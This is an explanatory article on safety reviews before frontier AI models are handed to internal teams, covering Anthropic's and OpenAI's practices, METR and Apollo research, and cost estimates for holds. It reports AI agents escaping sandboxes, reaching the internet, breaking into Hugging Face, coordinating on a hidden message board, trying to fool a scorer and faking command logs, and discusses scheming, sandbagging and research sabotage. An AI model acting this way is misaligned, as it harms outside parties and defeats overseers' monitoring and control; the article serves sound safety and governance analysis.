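# Safety review before a newly trained AI model is handed to other teams

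## What is handed over, and to whom

The handover of a new AI model is the moment when people or systems outside the training team first get access to it. A pre-handover review is the set of tests, and the decision that follows them, that the company must complete before then. The practice mainly concerns the developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. Before selling a new model, these companies usually have their own staff use it to write code, run experiments and look for faults. Use by a company's own staff and systems is called internal deployment, whether or not a public release follows.

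The internal period varies a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its only figure for GPT-5 is the three weeks of pre-launch access that OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and OpenAI's staff may well have had the model for longer. Some models stay internal. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic rated it slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the disclosure.

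### From training run to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document published with it, covers the model's early period inside the company in some detail.

Anthropic first pretrained the model to predict text, using a very large collection of web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. This produced a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Further training, called post-training, turned the text predictor into an assistant with a particular character that refuses certain requests. During training, Anthropic saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic's word is "snapshots"), and these are what other teams receive. The company also had a helpful-only version, without trained refusals or other safeguards, which let testers measure what the model can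 do when it does not refuse.

"The model" therefore refers to several related files. Anthropic's published test figures describe the final snapshot unless the company states otherwise, but its staff first worked with an early one, so the April scores don't measure how safe the February handover was.

With previous models, Anthropic's staff could start using a snapshot as soon as it looked ready on the capability and safety tests that the company runs during training. For Mythos Preview, the company first limited the earliest deployable version to a small group for 24 hours and kept it out of agentic tools, such as Claude Code, in which a model runs commands and edits files over many steps. During that window, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. They were mainly concerned with alignment, meaning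 whether the model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Research leadership reviewed the resulting recommendation before the company lifted the block, and widespread staff use began on 24 February 2026.

Training continued after that date. Anthropic changed its methods several times in response to how the model behaved when staff used it, and it shared some of the earlier versions with pilot users outside the company. On 7 April it announced the model and offered it to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. It decided against general release. Strictly speaking, each new version that reached staff in those six weeks was a new handover, but the 24-hour window Anthropic describes was a check on the first.

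### Training already runs the model

A model already runs during reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training, before there is anything to hand to other teams. The training system runs the model on a task to produce an attempt. A grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model, scores the attempt. The system then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and repeats the cycle many times. When the task is to repair a program or find a security hole, an attempt consists largely of actions such as executing code, opening files and calling network services.

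On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model still in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. A safety review at handover would have come too late to prevent the breach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

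For this reason, some of OpenAI's rules apply whenever a model uses tools, no matter who is using the model. By August 2026, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It extended the requirement to every tool-using run of its newer Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

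A checkpoint can also be put to use before its successor has finished training. In September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends taking checkpoints from training runs and, after a safety analysis, using them to attack its own sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which models train.

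### The usual recipients

Evaluation teams and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) usually receive the model first. These teams are small, and they often work with fewer safeguards than later recipients because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could have answered. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial comparing people who worked on virology protocols with its help, with an older model's help, or with neither model. Sandboxes and the small number of testers have to make up for the missing refusals.

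When a model is handed to research engineers, the number of users jumps and the permissions grow even more. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's employees can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues write that internal models, or the staff who use them, can often also reach training infrastructure, safety-testing pipelines, security controls and model weights. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other agentic work, is nearly universal inside the company. The median researcher there produced more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. These figures do not separate unreleased models from released ones, but they suggest how fast a new checkpoint could spread once it is available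 in staff tools. People cannot review that much activity by hand, so automated monitors do most of the supervision.

Product teams build an application around the model. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission published by the OECD, describes how the company adds product-level protections such as monitoring and enforcement after it has aligned and red-teamed a model. This stage adds safeguards, but the model also runs in a wider variety of settings. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview mostly covered the underlying model, under a range of instructions and tool set-ups, rather than focusing specifically on the company's products. A product team may therefore receive a model whose test record only partly covers what the team is about to build.

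Contractors who rate outputs are by far the largest group of non-employees with access to the model. Anthropic hires them through data-work platforms to choose between answers, test safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Most of them only converse with the model, so their access looks modest next to an engineer's. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows the risk when safeguards do not cover these users. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms while the company's filters against weapons misuse were not running. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic could not find suspect conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

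Outside evaluators are also few. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control. Such testers traditionally get little besides the model, but that is starting to change. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They can examine the company's practices as well as the model.

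The recipient need not be a person. A company can use a new model for the research that produces the next one, with few people involved at any step. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model this way, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Stages and access

The companies' public documents more often describe a handover as a change of stage, or a change in what a model can reach, than as a transfer between departments. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it "gated the model's availability in agentic internal tools", and did not name the engineering department as a recipient. This makes practical sense because the same engineer may first use a checkpoint in a sandboxed test and a week later in a tool that can edit the company's code. Delaney and colleagues count even the use of a publicly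 released model as internal use if staff run it with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. On that view, a change of permissions can deserve a review even if no new file has moved.

The clearest statement of this approach is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, four months after OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI distinguishes three stages:

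- Research, in which it trains, tests and uses models in sandboxed environments.
- Internal deployment, in which employees use models for practical work.
- External deployment, in which models become available to people and organisations more broadly.

A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and OpenAI's safety bodies may examine the decision. OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment during research, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage, and it now holds that frontier training should happen without live internet access. A tight sandbox would get in the way once employees use the model for real work, so OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

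These stages match the list of recipients only roughly. OpenAI's research stage includes "use" as well as training and testing, so a second research group could take over a checkpoint inside the sandbox without the model moving to the next stage. Contractors and outside evaluators are even harder to place because they are neither employees nor the general public. The name of the stage may not be enough to determine whether a handover needs a review, so reviewers also have to ask what the recipient will be able to do with the model.

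### From release rules to rules for internal use

Safety policies began to address internal deployment fairly late. When OpenAI described its approach for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it gave the example of external red-teamers testing GPT-4 before its public release. The first company safety frameworks date from the same year. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, and specify what the company must do when a model approaches one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compared the twelve policies published by March 2025.

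Most of the duties in these documents applied at release, but some also covered development from the start. The UK government's 2023 guide to emerging safety practice mentioned readiness to pause "development or deployment", and METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve policies and for halting development in seven. But a model had to be more dangerous to trigger limits on development than on deployment. Under the early OpenAI framework that METR quotes, the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, but could go on developing one that scored "high". The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar gap. A High capability holds up deployment until safeguards are sufficient, but only a Critical one requires safeguards during development regardless of release plans. A model between these two thresholds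 could stay inside the company, where these clauses did much less to govern who might use it and for what.

Researchers turned to that gap in 2025 and published papers devoted to internal deployment. The International AI Safety Report of that year, which Delaney and colleagues quote, said that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address internal use in some form. Companies changed their practices more slowly. Anthropic says its 24-hour window in February 2026 was the first time it had arranged such a review before widespread staff use.

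Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the company has long favoured mandatory risk assessment for commercially released models. By November 2026 he was also asking for binding rules that, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

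## Why test a model before other teams can use it

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a company can put outsiders at risk by using a powerful AI model in-house, or even just by keeping it on its servers. Most safety testing, by contrast, protects the customer. Carmakers only need to finish crash tests before cars go on sale, because the people inside are the ones most at risk. METR still wanted companies to test AI models before release, but if staff have already used a model for months, that test can't prevent harm from their use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, comparing an internal AI accident to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

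METR named three dangers: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and models that pursue unintended goals. Three months later Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, published a longer paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which concentrated on what could go wrong when a company uses its best model to do AI research. Together the two papers describe five ways a new checkpoint can cause harm, and a test at handover helps much more with some than with others.

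### How a new checkpoint can cause harm

A handover test has less effect on the risk of theft than on other risks. An intruder or a dishonest employee could copy the weights from the company's servers, remove any refusals, and use the model for an attack. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them. METR points out that a company can end misuse of a product by withdrawing it and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but thieves can target it for as long as it keeps the weights. A handover adds to the risk if recipients can copy the files or retrain the model, and adds much less if they can only send it requests.

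By testing a model, the company can at least learn how much protection the weights need, so that it can delay the handover until its security is good enough. Stix and colleagues suggest a demanding standard, level SL4 or higher on a published scale of weight security, by the time internal systems could replace a top AI researcher. But it is better to act before training. METR wanted companies to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building one that they cannot handle safely. Anthropic has since done something similar, delaying pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to a Business Today article that relayed a report by Axios.

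An insider who wants to misuse a model needs access, a model that will comply, and nobody watching. Helpful-only versions are designed to comply. In Transformer's examples, an insider gets a model to hand its own weights to a foreign government, or strips out its filters and has it run a large cyberattack. Stix and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an employee who can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every request) tells the model always to act in that employee's interest.

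A capability test can show how much the model would help such a person. Reviewers can then limit who gets the helpful-only version and require logging. But the test provides no information about the person, and it cannot detect a badly configured platform. Only a check of the actual set-up could have found that Anthropic's contractors were working on a platform without weapons filters.

Stix and colleagues worry that a few executives at an AI company with sole access to a very capable model could use it to gain political power and, in the extreme case, to stage a coup. They suggest that companies and outside researchers develop tests of a model's ability and tendency to help with a coup. Such a test will not stop the executives if they are the ones who decide what to do with the results, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to see the results too.

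Tests are more useful against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Suppose that training has rewarded a model for finishing tasks by whatever means worked. Engineers then give it tools and credentials, and it gets round an obstacle in a way that nobody approved. If no monitor catches this, the model may damage someone else's system. Before the handover, testers can give the model a similar obstacle in a sandbox and see whether it stops. If it doesn't, the company can retrain it or hand it over with fewer permissions. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read information, to write new code or data, and to execute, for example by merging code without a person's approval. Reviewers could use the same distinction, since a fault that is harmless in a model that can only read may be serious in one that can execute.

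This risk was already present before the incidents of summer 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied AI agents, meaning models at work in agentic tools, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR hedged the claim with "plausibly" and "minimal", but the companies were already using these models, and METR had seen non-public information from all four.

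Subtle sabotage of research is harder to test for. A model writing the code for an experiment could distort the result, and if the researchers accept it, the company may base a decision on it. The model might alter a few figures, leave out an inconvenient finding or encourage people to pursue an approach that won't work. Transformer notes that nobody knows the right answer in advance in research, so small distortions are very difficult to catch. Testers can set up tasks in which the model would gain something from sabotage and check for it, but a model that sabotages rarely, or only when the work appears real, will probably pass.

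Stix and colleagues are mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model could deliberately do poorly on tests of its dangerous abilities, which would make the results worthless, so they want experts to test for scheming before any internal use. Checking the model's work is probably more dependable than testing the model. Stix and colleagues suggest capping the share of critical code that a model may write autonomously and strictly reviewing that code.

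The damage can spread furthest when a company uses the model to build the next one. The model may write training code, produce training data, or act as a teacher whose outputs a new model learns to imitate (distillation). A flaw, or a back door that the model planted, can then pass to the successor, which may in turn help train another model. It is better to review the model before this work starts, because cleaning up afterwards requires tracing everything the model contributed. Reuters reported, according to Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation.

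Stix and colleagues worked through an example of how AI research assistants could speed up progress. Suppose that better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that the assistants raise this factor to nine. Since 9^0.5 = 3, a year of ordinary progress would then take six months. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that reviewers could have half as long to examine each new model, while models were doing more of the company's research.

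### What METR and Apollo recommended

METR wanted companies, at a minimum, to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, monitor internal use, and publish how they make decisions about development and internal use. It called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR also objected to secrecy, because a company that announces a model only at release may have exposed the public to risk for months without anyone outside the company knowing.

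Stix and colleagues designed a checkpoint that a model must pass before staff can use it. An internal deployment team would test the model, apply restrictions and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether to allow internal use and, if so, who could use the model and for what. For example, security researchers might get full access while sales staff get none. Before internal use began, the company would share test results and a system card with selected staff and government agencies. It could also draw up emergency plans with governments. To limit the burden, Stix and colleagues tied the restrictions to capability thresholds, as companies' safety frameworks already did.

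The paper acknowledges that its authors knew little about the companies' actual practice, and much of it describes what could happen. It favors a board of outside experts but concedes that a company might be able to overrule or dissolve the board. Still, it identifies only two ways for a company to learn that a model is too risky for internal use, both imperfect: testing it beforehand, or waiting for something to go wrong, as it did in July 2026.

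### The Hugging Face incident

The incident began in early July during a safety test, in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. As is common in such tests, OpenAI had left out safeguards that its customers' models have. Agents found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model it did not intend to release.

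METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

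OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on the motive for the attack. OpenAI stresses that agents looked for solutions online, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a lot. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own command records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These fakes were all small trials, but a company that hopes to detect quiet sabotage from those records should take them seriously.

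All of this happened before any handover to general staff. OpenAI was still evaluating the model, so a rule that takes effect when engineers receive a model, or at public release, would not have applied. Even a rule that covered evaluators would have missed the earliest episodes, because agents had started leaving each other messages in May, during training.

A review before the July evaluations could have made a difference if the reviewers had seen the training record. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July,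 responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

This evidence was enough for a reviewer to hold the model back. However, OpenAI measured the trends afterwards, using monitors it had improved with knowledge of the incident, so a reviewer in early July would have seen them less clearly. People also saw the June alert and let the run continue. A rule about handovers would not have helped if the reviewers had made the same judgement.

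A handover rule also has the problem that the review itself can cause damage. Tests of dangerous abilities are a large part of any review, and in this case the damage happened during one. A company cannot make passing a hacking test a condition for running the first one, but it can check in a tighter sandbox whether the model tends to break out before measuring its full ability with safeguards off. Monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, covered many training runs and most internal coding but not these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of METR's agreement with the company.

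After the incident, OpenAI also tested how often models tried to compromise infrastructure under different conditions. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. A review under customer conditions could therefore have passed a model that was dangerous under the conditions its evaluators used, so reviewers need to test the set-up that the next recipient will have.

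### What a hold is worth

Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on several quantities that nobody knows well, but invented numbers can show how they combine. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new checkpoint has a serious fault, a 50% chance that the review finds such a fault, and a loss of $200 million if nobody finds it. The expected saving from the review is:

0.01 × 0.5 × $200 million = $1 million

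If the hold costs less than $1 million in staff time and lost work, it saves money on average. If each day of delay costs $250,000, the company should be willing to wait up to four days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 million |
| The chance of a serious fault is 0.1% | $100,000 |
| The review finds only 10% of faults | $200,000 |
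| The loss is $2 billion | $10 million |
| Monitoring after handover would prevent 60% of the same losses anyway | $400,000 |

The same calculation shows when to stop testing. If another week of tests raises the detection rate from 50% to 55%, it saves a further $100,000, which is much less than a week of delay costs in this example. If the review wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and each false alarm costs $4 million in further delay, the expected cost is about $200,000, or a fifth of what the review saves at a 50% detection rate. Even with no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of a serious fault.

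These numbers will change as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. A hold that looks excessive for one model may therefore be justified for a more capable one.

Irreversible harm can change the answer completely. Including a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion loss, again with a 50% chance that the review prevents it, raises the expected saving by $5 million. Most of the review's value now comes from the rarest event, whose probability nobody can measure. Waiting also lets the company decide later, because it can still hand the model over next week but cannot take back stolen weights. When no later gain could make up for a loss, an average is a poor guide, and it makes more sense for the company to set a limit on the probability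 it will accept.

Even a small risk per checkpoint adds up over many handovers. If each of 50 checkpoints has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one has such a fault is about 40%. A review that finds half of these faults lowers the chance that at least one gets through to about 22%. Checkpoints from the same training run probably share faults, so the real chances would differ from these estimates.

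The company that pays for a hold is often not the one that would bear the loss. Hugging Face, for example, suffered some of the consequences of OpenAI's test. If a company would bear only $20 million of a $200 million loss, a hold worth $1 million to everyone together is worth only $100,000 to the company. This illustrates METR's argument about outsiders and is a strong reason not to let the company alone decide how long a hold lasts.

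### The case for early internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the best case for letting staff use a model early. It describes how limited internal use of a long-running model, which the company withdrew and later restored, exposed faults that its tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Testers have to write their tasks in advance, while engineers give the model messy code, conflicting instructions and jobs that run for days. OpenAI turned the faults into new tests and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. If that holds generally, a company that keeps staff from using a model until it passes every test will learn less about it and have worse tests for the next model.

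A hold also delays safety work, because the people waiting for the model include those who build monitors, look for holes in sandboxes and study alignment. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident include using its own models to test its research environments regularly. Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work relevant to AI safety. If so, each week of delay leaves safety staff with an older model, while people outside the company may be getting better ones.

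Stix and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which the company with the best models uses them to get further ahead. A careful company that holds a model back could lose its lead to a careless rival that doesn't wait, and the public would then be no safer. Caution can also slow a company's own research. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular internal system "at expense to internal acceleration".

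These arguments are strong against long holds but much weaker against short ones. Anthropic's 24-hour window would take up about 2% of a six-week internal period, which seems unlikely to decide a race. A 14-day wait would take up a third of that period, so the harm to research is a more serious concern. OpenAI's case for early use also depends on conditions the company itself stresses, which are that few people had access, the company monitored what they did, and it could withdraw the model. That supports an early trial with a small group, but not giving a new checkpoint to the whole company on the first day.

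### Widening access in stages

Staged access is meant to let a company learn from early use without taking all the risk at once. Fortune (2025) describes how a company might let a small group of internal testers use a model and assess the results before giving it to more people. For an internal handover, the company could start with evaluators in a tightly restricted sandbox, then give a few dozen staff access to the model without powerful tools, and then add tools under close monitoring. Using the model to help develop its successors could come last. The early groups could include safety researchers, which would address much of the objection that testing delays safety work.

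In the invented example, the review leaves a 0.5% chance of an undetected fault that would cause a $200 million loss, so the expected loss is $1 million. If a pilot group finds half of the remaining faults, and its limited permissions keep the damage to $10 million in those cases, the expected loss falls to 0.0025 × $10 million + 0.0025 × $200 million, or $525,000. The pilot therefore reduces the expected loss by $475,000, and its members get some work done in the meantime.

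A gradual rollout works only if faults appear early and do limited damage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before a company has fully dealt with them. The same can happen when a model is used only inside a company, if even one agent can reach the internet. The Hugging Face attack needed no ordinary users. Limiting a pilot to 20 people also does little to limit the damage if each of them can launch thousands of agents.

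Releasing a model in stages also does little to prevent theft, because the weights are on the company's servers no matter who uses the model. An insider in the first group may get the model when it has the fewest safeguards. Sabotaged research or a flaw in a successor model might take months to appear, long after a two-week pilot has ended.

Staging makes it easier for a developer to be cautious, but competitors can still skip the stages. According to Business Today, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, and that the company may slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. Anthropic can accept that cost, but making its competitors do the same would take an agreement or a law.

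## Which handovers need approval, and who gives it

When a company shares a model in stages, somebody has to decide each time whether it may go to the next stage. The company also needs a rule about which events require a decision.

Suppose reviewers clear a checkpoint on Monday for 50 engineers working in a sandbox. On Tuesday the training team trains the model further, on Wednesday the engineers connect the model to the internet, and on Thursday the company opens it to all staff. A rule that requires a review of every new checkpoint would cover only Tuesday's change, because the weights stay the same after that. A rule that requires a review whenever access changes would cover only Wednesday's and Thursday's. If the company only reviews models that reach a new level of dangerous ability, it may not review any of these changes.

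A training run can save far more checkpoints than anyone will use, so reviewing them all would be wasteful. Reviewing only models that reach a capability threshold reduces the number of reviews, but the company has to test a model to learn whether it has reached the threshold. Thresholds can also miss a model that behaves worse than its predecessor without being more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several triggers for review, and both say much more about release than about internal use.

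### What triggers a review at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025 tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of its thresholds, unless an earlier report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

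- A frontier model that it plans to release.
- An agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it.
- A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or publishing its weights.
- A small update or a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

At OpenAI, a purely internal handover can trigger a review, but only if the agent is "significant" and the advance "substantial". OpenAI doesn't define either word numerically and leaves doubtful cases to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. OpenAI can also choose a checkpoint for review during training if it expects the model to pose a severe risk before release. A model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold normally needs no extra safety measures.

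Once a model reaches High, the rules for internal use depend on the type of danger. For cyberattack, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". It reasons that a model that can hack and work for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. A small pilot might not count as large-scale. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, but it also requires strong security while it develops the model.

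The framework's requirements are lightest for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. At that level, the table of requirements lists only security controls. It seems these requirements should be stricter than those for other models, since staff would use this model heavily and might well use it to develop its successor. Elsewhere, the framework suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for High models that can also act autonomously for long periods, but only as a "potential response".

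A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. Its threshold for a disaster is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

This second framework is better on what happens after an approval. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For a model subject to the EU's AI Act, it will update the safety report if further post-training materially changes what the model can do, if new connections to OpenAI's own systems materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. These triggers would suit internal handovers well. In the example above, they could apply to both Tuesday's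 training and Wednesday's internet access, if the framework covered the model and OpenAI judged the changes large enough.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has added earlier triggers for approval, including the safety review between its stages. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring the company to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. In November, *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Such a rule covers training runs and hacking tests, where the trouble started in 2026, without anyone having to decide whether they count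 as deployments.

### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. It was still working on the update in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite followed evidence that Astra was close to Critical in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also covered the announcement.

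Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* designated Astra OpenAI's first Critical model, still under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November.

The delay matters because the 2025 text contains no standard for Critical safeguards. Under it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified one. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra in September, so it may have settled on a standard by then. Still, a post about one model is a weaker basis for later approvals than a general rule. The team behind the next Critical model would have to work out which of Astra's safeguards also apply to theirs, when it probably wants to get on with the work.

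### What triggers a review at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day that widespread staff use of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic had just held the model back for a 24-hour review. Version 3.0 did not require this review, so the company could drop it without changing that policy.

The policy relies mainly on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic includes an internal model if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. It automatically includes any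 model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic must sometimes publish an analysis before its next report is due. It has 30 days to do so after determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. If Anthropic had made a similar determination on the first day of wide staff use of Mythos Preview, the deadline would have been 26 March, 12 days before it announced the model. The public would have learned about the model earlier, which is part of what METR asked for in 2025. But staff would already have been using it for a month, so the rule cannot replace a review before handover.

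Anthropic also has to look back at decisions to deploy such models internally between reports, explain how it made them, and discuss whether they still appear reasonable. This review comes too late to stop a bad handover, but it is a useful check on the people who decide, especially if they know in advance that they will have to explain their decisions.

The rule for internal models has become narrower since February. Version 3.0 included internal models that posed significant extra risks of any kind the policy covered, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 mentions only misalignment and automated research, so an internal model whose main new danger is weapons knowledge no longer has to appear in a Risk Report for that reason alone. The change is harder to defend because Anthropic relies on tens of thousands of contractors to rate outputs, so unreleased models are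 not used only by a small group of employees.

For automated research, Anthropic sets a high threshold, at which a model could double the rate of AI progress. The policy gives an example. If growth in computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of three per year, normal progress is:

3 × 3 = 9 times per year

At double the rate, a company would make two years of progress in one:

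9 × 9 = 81 times per year

Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily be enough to reach the threshold, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. A model could therefore do a large share of the company's coding and remain below the threshold. If a model is above it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

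The table compares the main triggers. It covers written rules and announced requirements, and leaves out one-off practices such as the 24-hour window.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint for staff | Safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment | No test before staff use required in version 3.0 |
| More training | Safety documentation proposed before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Published analysis if the internal model's risks grow far enough |
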